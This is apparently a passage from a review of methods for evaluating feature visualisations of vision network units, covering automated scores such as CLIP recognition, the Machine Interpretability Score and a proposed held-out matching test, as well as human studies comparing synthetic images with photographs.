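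To test an image with CLIP, Görgün and colleagues write 80 descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a [class name]". They average CLIP's numerical representations of each class's descriptions and check which average is closest to its representation of the image. For ResNet-50, CLIP correctly classifies 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 7% of the Fourier method's. It correctly classifies only 69% of real photographs, so the score could hardly measure any further improvement on VITAL.

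CLIP wasn't used to make the images, which is an advantage. But it compares an image with a class name, and an accurate image may match the name badly, as the bell pepper fragments showed. Most hidden units don't have a name to compare with.

For hidden neurons, a synthetic image can be scored by the share of the 50 most activating photographs that it beats, meaning that it activates the neuron more than they do. Görgün and colleagues report average scores of 56% for VITAL, 31% for the Fourier method and 26% for MACO. An image that beat all 50 photographs would score 100%, so at most about a quarter of the MACO images can have done so. The rest would have failed the rule of Zimmermann and colleagues. VITAL scored higher than the other two methods even though they maximise activation and it does not, which suggests that their settings suited these neurons badly.

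### What happens when a score picks the settings?

Görgün and colleagues varied the number of reference photographs VITAL used for ResNet-50, and also tried mixing in photographs of other classes. They reported three scores for each variation.

| Reference images | Recognised by ResNet-50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.47% | 40 | 57.6% |
| 10 | 99.83% | 49 | 62.4% |
| 20 | 99.87% | 54 | 62.9% |
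| 50 | 99.90% | 59 | 66.6% |
| 100 | 99.77% | 59 | 65.7% |
| With 5 from other classes | 99.97% | 73 | 61.0% |
| With 10 from other classes | 99.83% | 87 | 56.2% |
| With 20 from other classes | 99.93% | 113 | 47.3% |

Choosing by each score would give a different row. FID is best with 5 reference images, but CLIP's recognition rate is highest with 50 and is 9 percentage points lower with 5. ResNet-50's own accuracy is highest for a set contaminated with the wrong classes, although its lead over the clean set of 50 is only about two images in 3,000. ResNet-50's accuracy also stays above 99.9% with 20 wrong photographs in the set, while CLIP's rate falls by almost a third.

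FID scores are probably better with small reference sets because FID compares the variety in two sets of images as well as their average. An image based on 5 photographs keeps some of their peculiarities, so a collection of such images varies more, as real photographs do. Averaging over 50 removes the peculiarities and leaves a more typical image, which may be why CLIP recognises it more easily. The typical image is arguably more useful to someone who wants to know what a class output responds to in general. This would be a reason to ignore FID here, but it depends on a judgement about the purpose of the image, which no score provides.

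DeepInversion, the older method that beat VITAL on FID, has a similar problem. It optimises images in batches, and reducing the batch size from 64 to 1 raises its FID from 36 to 124 and cuts CLIP's recognition rate from 30% to 5%. It would therefore have scored much worse in a comparison that ran it one image at a time.

Tuning does more harm the more strongly it optimises the score. Choosing among five sizes of reference set by CLIP's recognition rate optimises the score only weakly. Using gradients to make CLIP recognise the image would optimise it much more strongly, and would risk producing adversarial images for CLIP, just as ordinary activation maximisation does for the network under study. Trying hundreds of settings falls in between. A sensible precaution is to tune with one score and report a different one, on units not used for tuning.

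### Can a second network learn from the images?

A stricter test is whether a network can learn enough from the visualisations to work on real data. Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations*, trained a "teacher" network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and made 60,000 visualisations of its ten outputs. They then trained a "student" network on these images alone and tested it on real digits. They wanted to share what a network had learned from medical data without sharing the data, but the same test could be used to score visualisations.

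The generator that made the images had never been trained on photographs or digits, so it had no learned image prior. For each batch, the optimiser adjusted the generator's weights until the teacher's output for the target digit passed 0.99. Restarting the generator kept producing similar images, so before each run the researchers pushed its output towards or away from a few random classes.

A student with the teacher's architecture classified 95.5% of real digits correctly after training on the visualisations, compared with 99.3% after training on real digits. Guessing would give 10%, so the visualisations must have contained much of what the teacher had learned about digits.

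This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than any measure of realism does. To show the difference, Nikolaidis and colleagues made a second set of images that activated the right output but lay as far as possible from real digits in the layer before it. A student trained on these images still reached 94.3%. The plausibility score measures distance from real images in the network's intermediate layers, so it would presumably have rated the second set far worse than the first, even though the student learned almost as well from it.

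But the learning test doesn't measure whether people can recognise what the images show. In a repeat of the image-making step on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, other networks and five people were asked to name the class of 100 visualisations. A network with the teacher's architecture agreed with the teacher on 89% of them, and two larger networks agreed on 75% and 69%. The people agreed on between 16% and 40%, although they had recognised at least 84% of real photographs. Settings that do best on the learning test could therefore produce images that people can't read, as tuning for activation does, and would take more work to find.

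The result also depends heavily on the student. With the same 60,000 images, a simple fully connected network reached 49%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 23%. Both got over 90% when trained on real digits. The visualisations may contain patterns that only convolutional networks can use, much like the non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments.

The labels also affect the student's accuracy. With 60,000 images, it rose from 95.7% to 97.9% when the student received the teacher's probabilities for all ten digits instead of a single label. The extra information came from the labels, so a fair test of the images should use single labels.

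The number of images has an even larger effect. Accuracy was 63% with 400 visualisations and 95.7% with 80,000, but a person usually looks at one to nine. MACO takes about 23 seconds per image, so generating 60,000 images would take 16 days for each combination of settings.

One comparison shows how the test could help choose settings without anyone looking at an image. Stopping at a random threshold between 0.90 and 0.99 gave 95.7%, compared with 95.5% when always stopping at 0.99. That difference is within the variation between runs, so the exact stopping point hardly mattered within that range.

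Nikolaidis and colleagues kept adding restarts until the student's accuracy on the test digits stopped improving. This made the test digits part of the tuning, so the final accuracy is probably slightly too high. They could have avoided the problem by setting aside a third group of digits for deciding when to stop.

### One trade-off in place of many settings

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to replace the collection of penalties with a single principle. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ among natural images. They look for the distribution of images that stays as close as possible to $p$ while giving the unit an average activation of at least $m$. If they measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the answer is

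$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}$$

where a higher target $m$ requires a higher $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ this gives ordinary images, and as $\beta$ grows, strongly activating images become more common.

The most probable image under $q$ maximises $a(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)$, which is activation minus a penalty for improbable images, with weight $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Ordinary feature visualisation maximises the same kind of objective with a rough substitute for $\log p$, so it searches for the peak of a distribution like $q$.

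Zhou and colleagues argue that searching for the most probable image is a mistake, because it can be unlike any typical one. For images of random noise with 150,000 independent values, the most probable image is plain grey. A typical sample lies about 390 standard deviations away from it and looks like static. Huszár's example of the noise-detecting neuron shows the same problem. Zhou and colleagues propose sampling from $q$ instead, which they do by steering a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step.

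They tested the principle on an artificial problem with two-dimensional points instead of images, where they knew $p$ exactly. They compared their distribution with a hard cutoff, which keeps only points above some activation, much as a list of top dataset examples does. At the same average activation, their distribution stayed closer to $p$. For target average activations of 5, 6 and 7, its distance from $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.15, 0.31 and 0.51, compared with 0.20, 0.42 and 0.62 for the cutoff.

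These distances also show how far the distribution must move from $p$ to reach a higher activation, but the theory doesn't determine how far it should move. A researcher still has to choose $m$ or $\beta$. Choosing one number is better than choosing a dozen, partly because it would be easy to publish samples at several values and let readers see what changes. But nobody knows $p$ for real photographs, so the diffusion model has to stand in for it, which brings back the worry that details in the picture come from the generator.

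The definitions are also open to dispute. Zhou and colleagues treat a high average activation as faithfulness and closeness to natural images as interpretability. Static that excites a unit very strongly therefore counts as highly faithful, even if nothing like it appears in the unit's normal inputs. Their principle would rarely produce such static, because the image prior $p$ makes it improbable, but the principle doesn't check how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

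## Could matching images to units on held-out data serve as a test?

An informative visualisation of a unit should help us work out which new photographs excite that unit. Held-out agreement measures this as the rate at which a judge correctly matches a unit's visualisation to the unit's responses on images not used to make or tune the visualisation. The judge can be a person, a model that measures how similar two images look, or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

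This test doesn't require a ground truth about what a unit means, because the correct answers come from running photographs through the network and recording the unit's activations.

### How the test would work

1. Split the photographs at random into two sets, one for making and tuning visualisations and one for testing. Split the units of a layer in the same way.
2. Visualise the tuning units with every candidate setting, and keep the setting that gives the judge the most correct matches.
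3. Freeze the settings, the random seeds, the choice of judge and the wording of any prompt.
4. Make one visualisation for each test unit.
5. For each test unit, pick nine other units from the same layer as distractors. From the test photographs, take one that strongly activates the test unit and one that strongly activates each distractor. Replace any distractor photograph that also strongly activates the test unit, since it would be a second right answer.
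6. Show the judge the visualisation and the ten photographs in random order, and ask which photograph belongs to it.

Splitting the photographs matters most for methods such as VITAL, which optimise an image towards reference photographs. If the same photographs appeared in the test, the judge would only have to recognise them.

A single photograph may be an odd example of what a unit responds to, so it would be better to show the judge a set of photographs for each of the ten units. The judge would then choose which unit the visualisation belongs to.

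The test depends on relative similarity, so the visualisation doesn't have to look like a photograph. For example, a similarity model could correctly match the diagonal strokes of feature 9984 as long as they look slightly more like the photograph with a diagonal layout than like the other nine.

### How many correct matches would be convincing?

With 40 test units and ten candidates each, a judge who guesses will get 4 right on average. The probability of $k$ correct guesses is

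$$P(k) = \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{40-k}$$

Adding this up from $k = 9$ gives about 1.5%, so 9 or more correct matches would be good evidence that the judge isn't just guessing. A judge who was guessing would get 8 or more right 4.2% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the 40 choices are independent. They aren't if the judge matches ten visualisations to ten sets of photographs and uses each set once, because one mistake then causes at least one other. With four such groups of ten, a judge who guesses at random still gets 4 right on average, but the probability of getting 9 or more right rises to 2.1%.

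Nine correct matches would also mean 31 wrong ones, so a result can rule out guessing even when the visualisations are poor guides. The size of the score is more useful than whether it passes a threshold. A score of 22 out of 40 is 55%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Testing 400 units would reduce the margin to about 5 points. Making the 400 visualisations would take less than seven hours at a minute per image.

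Keeping the best of many settings inflates this score too, so the test needs units that weren't used to choose the setting. Suppose a researcher tries 16 settings on 20 tuning units, and every setting is no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. If the results are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one setting will get 5 or more units right, a score of at least 25%. On new units, that setting would score about 10%.

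### Comparing two settings

To compare two settings, researchers should test both on the same units, with the same candidate photographs. Some units are much easier to match than others, so a setting could score higher simply because it was tested on easier ones.

The analysis should also be paired, which means looking at the units where the two settings gave different results. Suppose that setting A gets 22 of 40 right and setting B gets 14, in this pattern:

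| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 12 | 10 |
| **A wrong** | 2 | 16 |

The 28 units where both settings succeed or both fail don't show which setting is better. On each of the other 12, only one setting succeeds, and on 10 of them it is A. If the settings were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that succeeds, and a split at least this uneven would happen 3.9% of the time. A standard test that treats the two results as coming from separate groups of units gives 7%.

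Pairing doesn't always make a result look stronger. The same totals of 22 and 14 could come from 16 wins for A and 8 for B, and a split at least that uneven would happen 15% of the time by chance. Researchers should publish the result for each unit as well as the totals.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) is the closest existing work. It automates a two-choice task that researchers had previously given to people, and the resulting measure is called the Machine Interpretability Score. For each task, the judge gets nine images that strongly activate a unit ($E^+$) and nine that activate it very weakly ($E^-$), then picks which of two further photographs strongly activates the unit.

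The judge is DreamSim, a similarity model built from several vision networks and adjusted to agree with people about which images look alike. Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a photograph $q$ and the images in a set $E$, $q^+$ for the photograph that activates the unit strongly, and $q^-$ for the other one. The judge's confidence in the right answer is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha \big[\, s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-) \,\big]\Big)$$

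where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how confident the judge is. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks.

The paper sets $\alpha$ to 0.16, but this can't be right as written. DreamSim's similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the bracket is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 would cap the score at 0.65. The paper reports scores of 0.99, so the code presumably divides by 0.16. For example, if $q^+$ has similarities of 0.50 to $E^+$ and 0.30 to $E^-$, while $q^-$ has 0.32 and 0.36, the bracket is 0.24. Dividing by 0.16 gives 1.5, and $p$ is 0.82.

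The score averages confidence rather than counting correct answers. A judge that always picked the right photograph by a tiny margin would score just above 0.5, but its held-out agreement would be 100%.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the machine's score against the responses collected for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, in which about 30 people judged each of 767 units. When the explanations were dataset examples, the correlation between the score and people's accuracy was 0.80 across units. Only 30 responses per unit give a noisy measure of people's accuracy, and the researchers estimate that this noise limits the correlation to about 0.82.

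They also tested whether the score could predict how people would do on new units. For each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave the task to 236 new participants. People did better on the high-scoring units, and the correlation between score and performance was 0.85. Testing only the extremes tends to raise the correlation, so 0.80 probably better reflects how well the score works for ordinary units.

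All these results are for dataset examples. An appendix reports the same score for feature visualisations, but only as an average for each network, which has a correlation of 0.95 with people's average. There is therefore little evidence on whether DreamSim can judge individual visualisations. With dataset examples, two older similarity models, LPIPS and DISTS, did as well as DreamSim on network averages, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but their correlations for individual units were only 0.50 and 0.70. So a similarity model can rank networks very well and still be unreliable for single units, and choosing settings would require judging single units.

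A judge may also work better in some layers than in others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), an earlier attempt with LPIPS, found that LPIPS agreed with people for the early layers of ResNet-50, so it limited its further analysis to an early layer.

The test photographs are held out only in the sense that they aren't among the nine examples in the same task. They come from the 200 most activating and 200 least activating images in a dataset of over a million, so the score mostly measures how well the judge can tell apart the two extremes of a unit's responses.

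Even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance. Its units seemed to depend heavily on colour, and colour alone is often enough to match two photographs. The network's average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then fell as the network became more accurate. Across 835 networks, better classifiers also tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). A high score may therefore mean only that a unit responds to something simple.

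The paper compares settings for sparse autoencoders, but not for visualisations. In one layer of ResNet-50, strengthening the sparsity penalty raised the average score from 0.892 to as much as 0.922. Much the same approach could be used to compare penalties on the image in feature visualisation.

### Lessons from tests of text descriptions

Researchers who describe units in words have the same problem and have examined their tests more closely. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) gives a description to an image generator and checks whether the unit responds more strongly to the generated images than to ordinary photographs. One of its scores, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated image activates the unit more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 means the description is useless.

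They tried this on output units, using the class names as the correct descriptions. For ResNet18, a small classifier, the average AUC was 0.98 with the correct names and 0.47 with random ones. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *LINE* (2026), a method for describing units in vision networks.

CoSy could test a visualisation indirectly, by scoring a vision-language model's description of it. But a low score would be hard to interpret, because the visualisation, the description or the image generator could be the cause.

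In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) examined whether such scores can detect a description that is too narrow or too broad. They started with correct labels marking the photographs that fit the right description. They deleted half of these labels at random in the missing labels test, and added as many wrong labels as there were right ones in the extra labels test. A reliable score should fall in both tests, but only 5 of the 18 they examined passed.

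Many scores fail because units respond rarely. Suppose that a unit is active on 1% of photographs, and that a description fits all of those and an equal number of others. Half of the photographs that fit the description don't activate the unit, yet the AUC falls only from 1 to 0.995, because the description is right about nearly all the photographs that don't activate the unit. The ordinary correlation, which passed both tests, falls from 1 to 0.70.

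Oikarinen and colleagues classify the two-choice task used with people as roughly an AUC measure, so the automated version probably has the same weakness, which is that images can pass even if they are too general. If one photograph shows a dog and the other a car, a picture of a vague furry animal is enough to get the right answer for a dog unit. CoSy's scores, in contrast, can be high for descriptions that are too narrow. "Black cat" would score very well for a unit that responds to all cats, because every generated black cat would activate the unit.

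Their results suggest a second way to measure agreement. A similarity model could compare the visualisation with 10,000 random test photographs, and the score would be the correlation between each photograph's similarity to the visualisation and the unit's activation on it. They note that their framework also works for explanations that aren't text. The sample has to be large, because a unit that responds to one photograph in 1,000 would respond to only about ten in the sample. Adding many strongly activating photographs would make the sample more efficient, but when they did this, the correlation failed the extra labels test.

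The test items can also give away the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of text explanations for features of GPT-2, a small language model. Language models had judged whether marked words in short excerpts fitted each explanation. In 91% of the excerpts that activated the feature, the strongest activation was on the central word. A rule that ignored the explanation and checked only whether the central word was marked was 97.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models. The records didn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A rule that only counted the marks was 96.9% accurate and depended less on the reconstruction.

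With photographs too, if strongly activating ones tend to show a large object and weakly activating ones a plain background, a judge could choose correctly by picking the busier one, without using the visualisation. The ten-candidate test reduces this problem, because every candidate strongly activates some unit.

### What nobody seems to have tried

Language models and vision-language models already judge units, but from dataset examples rather than optimised images:

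- In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), a vision-language model sees a unit's top images, with heatmaps of where the unit is active, and decides whether it responds to one feature or several unrelated ones.
- *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) computes how clear a unit's common theme is from numerical representations of its examples, and compares the result with people's judgements.
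- Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use captions of image patches. One language model infers a sparse-autoencoder feature's meaning from five of its top images. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the feature's activations on five other top images and five random ones.

Chiaburu and colleagues also use held-out data, but to test a text explanation, not a visualisation. They found that established measures of interpretability did not correlate with their score or with one another. A visualisation setting chosen using one measure may therefore not be the best by another.

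For optimised images, the only published results from a machine judge on this kind of task seem to be the whole-network average scores in the 2024 appendix. Nobody appears to have used held-out agreement to choose visualisation settings and then tested those settings, unchanged, on new units. Nobody seems to have tried a paired comparison of two settings, a choice among ten units from one layer, or a vision-language model as the judge of optimised images either. Such studies may exist under another name, since the test has no standard one.

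A vision-language model would be the more flexible judge, but its training data may include well-known visualisations with text explaining them. Testing on units from a newly trained network would avoid this problem.

### What a good result would mean

If the judge matches well above chance, the visualisations contain information that identifies their units. That is a better reason to prefer a setting than the images looking nice, but it wouldn't show that a visualisation isolates what causes a unit to respond. Suppose a unit responds to blue water and its visualisation shows a fish. Most photographs of fish also contain water, so the judge would match the visualisation to the correct unit even though the fish isn't what causes the unit to respond.

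Matching images to strongly activating photographs also doesn't test a unit's weaker responses. People did much worse at the two-choice task when the photographs were less extreme, and machine judges might too. Researchers could repeat the test with photographs from the top 2% of activations instead of the most extreme ones, or use the correlation over random photographs.

The judge may also rely on the category of object alone. Colin and colleagues found that people understood a network's features better when the network grouped things into broad categories as people do. Similarity to people in fine visual detail mattered less. They compared only six networks, but the result suggests that category could account for many correct matches.

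Control tests can show what the judge relies on. The results below are invented, for 40 units with ten candidates each.

| What the judge sees | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| The unit's visualisation, with distractor units drawn at random from its layer | 22 |
| The same visualisation, with distractors from the same layer whose photographs show the same category | 12 |
| The visualisation cut into tiles and shuffled, with the random distractors | 10 |
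| A visualisation of an unrelated unit, with the random distractors | 4 |
| One dataset example instead of the visualisation, with the random distractors | 30 |

With random distractors, the judge gets 18 more right than it would by guessing. When all ten photographs show the same category, such as dogs, this advantage falls to 8, so more than half of it depended on the category. If a unit detects dogs in general, the judge should fail this harder test, so researchers should report both results.

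Shuffling the tiles destroys the layout but keeps most of the colour and texture. The judge still gets 10 right, so colour and texture alone account for about a third of its advantage over chance. A setting's images should therefore have to score above their own scrambled versions as well as above chance.

The unrelated visualisation checks whether the test items themselves give away the answer. It should come from a unit outside the ten candidates, since the judge would otherwise match the visualisation to that unit and score below chance. Chen ran the same kind of check with shuffled explanations. On test items built to remove the position cue, one scorer's correlation with the true activations fell from 0.331 to 0.013. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes a similar control. It defines an explanation's usefulness as the accuracy of people's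 predictions with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

The dataset example tests whether the judge can match a unit from a real photograph. That photograph should come from the set used to make and tune the visualisations. In the invented results, the judge can match 30 of the units from one photograph each, so the other 10 may be impossible to match. At least 8 of its 18 failures with visualisations therefore probably have another cause. In those cases, the visualisations may be misleading, or the judge may be bad at interpreting synthetic images. If the judge also failed with dataset examples, changing the visualisation settings would be unlikely to help.

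This baseline also limits what we can learn from the test about visualisation as a method. A copy of a strongly activating photograph would score very well, as it would on a measure of resemblance to dataset examples. Held-out agreement is therefore more useful for choosing between settings of one method than for showing that optimised images reveal anything that photographs don't.

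## What have studies with human participants shown?

Some researchers ask participants for ratings, such as how clear an image looks or how well it fits a name. Others set performance tasks, in which participants predict something about a unit from its visualisations and the researchers check the prediction against the network.

### Ratings measure intelligibility

If a researcher accidentally swapped the visualisations of two units, participants would still give each picture the same clarity rating, but in a performance task they would make wrong predictions. Ratings can therefore measure intelligibility but not faithfulness.

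The main human study in the VITAL paper, by Görgün and colleagues, relies largely on ratings. Its 58 volunteers first scored images of ten classes from 1 to 5 for how well the images fitted the class name. They then scored images of ten hidden neurons against each neuron's top photo crops. In both parts, VITAL's images received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods' images.

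In a third part, participants described images without knowing the class, and a text model measured how close each description was to the class name. The lowest 5% of descriptions had similarities below about 0.5 for VITAL images and below 0.25 for the other methods. This task is harder than rating an image, because participants must come up with the answer themselves. But descriptions are still scored against the class name, so an accurate visualisation that shows scattered pepper fragments could get a low score here too.

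People's impressions can also differ from their performance in the same experiment. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked participants how intuitive they found synthetic images as explanations of photographs that strongly activate a unit. Opinions varied widely and were neutral on average, but participants' predictions were well above chance. A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and the researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

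Participants' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy when they are shown synthetic images. In their 2023 comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues recorded how confident participants were in each prediction. Confident answers were right more often than less confident ones for almost every network when participants saw photographs, but for at most two networks when they saw synthetic images.

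### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski and colleagues ran the first performance study of hidden units, using channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel strongly and others that activated it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. The Machine Interpretability Score later automated this two-choice task. The reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs, and participants learned the right answer after each trial. To make the task as easy as possible, the researchers took the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's responses.

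The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 channels. Without reference images, participants scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they could not reliably work out the answer from the two photographs alone. A second laboratory experiment varied the number and type of reference images. Many of the same researchers later repeated the main comparison online, with nine trials per person.

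| Version of the task | Participants | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, same number of references | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong reference only | 23 | about 65% | 73% |
| Online repeat of the first experiment | 260 (130 per type of reference) | 65% | 84% |

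Synthetic images clearly help, but photographs helped more in every version of the task. In the first experiment, participants who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Results for photographs are fairly steady across the full versions of the task, while results for synthetic images range from 65% to 82%. The experiments used different people and partly different channels, and the first had only ten participants, so 82% may well be too high.

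The online repeat is the stronger evidence. The researchers made it large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original, under cautious assumptions about how noisy online answers would be. The gap was 19 points, about twice the original.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage, because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want explanations of how a unit behaves on natural inputs, which is a good answer if the goal is faithfulness. But people, like machine judges, can still succeed by matching details that merely appear alongside whatever activates the unit.

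The second experiment compared people who knew convolutional networks with people who didn't, and found no significant difference. Experience doesn't seem to make synthetic images much easier to use, at least in this task.

The first experiment also compared randomly chosen channels with channels that looked especially interpretable, many of them from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant. This result is a little reassuring about published figures that show only attractive examples. It also suggests that attractive images may not be much more useful for prediction than images of ordinary channels.

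### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to respond, they should be most useful when people have to identify which part of a photograph causes the response. Much of the same team tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit. Each copy had a square patch over part of it, with sides 40% as long as the image's. In one copy, the patch was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly.

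The experiment covered 18 channels of GoogLeNet and five conditions, with 50 online participants in each:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nine synthetic images | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| Nine photographs | 66 to 67% |
| Five photographs and four synthetic images | 66 to 67% |
| Nine photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66 to 67% |
| None | 60% |

People who saw no reference images did significantly worse than each of the other groups. The differences between the types of reference image were not significant.

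The right baseline here is 60%, not 50%, because people can guess without references that covering the main object will matter more than covering blue sky. The researchers also tested two simple rules that ignore the unit: picking the copy that leaves the main object more visible, and picking the copy whose patch hides the more uniform area. Both were right 63% of the time, so people who saw synthetic images did only about 4 points better than either rule.

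Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. The researchers excluded people who failed checks on attention and speed. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

The blurred photographs are a useful comparison because they show which part of each reference image matters most. Even with them, accuracy was no higher than 67%, so the task or the units may limit performance more than the references do. For many individual units, accuracy was only just above chance. People tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation, but this difference was often small.

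Synthetic images showed no significant advantage over photographs, but they could still be a few points better or worse. The margin of error is 3 or 4 points for each group, and so about 5 points for the difference between them. The task was designed to reveal whether synthetic images are especially good at showing causes, and the results don't support that claim.

### Nine networks and a slightly harder task

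The two earlier studies used only GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues used the task with two new photographs to test 767 units across nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. They tested photographs for all nine networks and synthetic images for all except the vision transformers. For the synthetic images, they set the step count and diversity weight by the rule described earlier.

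With photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images helped less for every network tested with them, but the type of network made more difference than it did with photographs. People did substantially better with synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50. They also did better with the resistant network's synthetic images than with those from any other network except GoogLeNet.

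This may be because the scores partly measure how well the optimisation suits the network. The resistant network has fewer adversarial patterns for an optimiser to exploit, and researchers have spent years adjusting this method on GoogLeNet. If the units themselves were much easier to understand in those two networks, people should have had a similar advantage with photographs, but they hardly did. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers sampled units from different kinds of layers in GoogLeNet. Still, it is some indirect evidence that the settings affect people's performance.

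They then made the task slightly harder for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained to match images with text. They drew the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of the unit's responses instead of using the most extreme photographs. People's accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images as references. It also fell sharply with photographs as references, but from a higher starting point.

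This may be the most damaging result for feature visualisation, because a unit's behaviour on ordinary images includes far more than its top 1% of responses. The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair because extreme and moderate activations might come from separate types of behaviour. They found that activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the extreme. This makes separate types of behaviour less likely, though a smooth distribution can still combine responses to different things.

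The result comes from only two networks with the same basic architecture, and from one way of making the images. Accuracy with synthetic images was already fairly low in the easy version, so it could not fall much further. The researchers tested photographs, but not synthetic images, at two harder levels.

### Did MACO or VITAL reverse the result?

Newer methods might produce images that help people more. Fel and colleagues tested MACO with an occlusion task like the one from 2021. Besides their ratings study, Görgün and colleagues later followed the same protocol to compare VITAL with MACO and other methods. This comparison had 42 participants and covered four class outputs and nine hidden neurons of ResNet-50.

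| Method | Accuracy, class outputs | Accuracy, hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier method | 90% | 87% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Can't visualise hidden neurons |

VITAL did best on hidden neurons, but its lead over MACO is uncertain. The reported percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, of which 120 were right for VITAL and 112 for MACO. Even if the answers were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. With only nine neurons, the result could also depend on which ones the researchers sampled.

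The reported results for VITAL and MACO don't reverse the earlier finding that photographs helped people more than synthetic images, because they include no group that was given photographs as references. They also include no group without references, so it's unclear how many answers people could have got right from the covered photographs alone. The scores are far above the 67% from 2021, but the network, the units and the participants were different too, so the better images may not be the reason.

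The task was also too easy to show which of the best methods produces more useful images. VITAL and DeepInversion both scored 100% on class outputs, although CLIP recognises more than twice as many of VITAL's images as of DeepInversion's.

### Can people succeed without understanding the unit?

Colin and colleagues argue that participants can solve the task with two new photographs without any idea of what the unit responds to. They see images that activate the unit weakly as well as images that activate it strongly, so they can work by elimination. If the weakly activating images all show corn and one of the new photographs shows corn, the other is probably the right answer.

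To test this, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only how well they understood what activates it.

Participants' baseline scores were 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% on a vision transformer called ViT-B/32 (46 participants). Both were significantly above chance, and the difference between them complicates comparisons between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. When Colin and colleagues subtract each network's baseline, the transformer is ahead, with about 26 points to ResNet-50's 23.

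Another reasonable correction is to divide each network's gain over its baseline by the largest gain possible. People can improve on ResNet-50's baseline of 60% by at most 40 points, and on the transformer's baseline of 53.6% by at most 46.4. ResNet-50's gain of 23 points is 57.5% of the possible improvement, and the transformer's gain of 26.4 points is 56.9%, so the networks are practically tied by this measure. Under either correction, ResNet-50's original 3-point lead can't be trusted.

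The shortcut matters less when comparing synthetic images with photographs. In some trials of the laboratory study by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw only one strongly activating image and had no weakly activating ones to help them eliminate an answer. They still did about 8 points better with photographs. The occlusion task has no weakly activating references either, although the simple rules showed that people can use other shortcuts there.

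Participants can also learn about a unit from weakly activating images, which show what it doesn't respond to, but this knowledge doesn't come from the visualisation that a researcher wants to evaluate. A comparison of settings should therefore leave these images out, or at least keep them the same for every setting.

#### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with their clicking and describing tasks, which they ran on sparse-autoencoder features. They scored the descriptions with an image-text model, which compares each one with crops from the photographs that activate the feature most, and a language model, which checks whether different people's descriptions agree.

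The score for a click depends on a heatmap of where the feature is active. Let $p$ be the share of the heatmap's pixels with lower values than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the share with values below the heatmap's average. The score is

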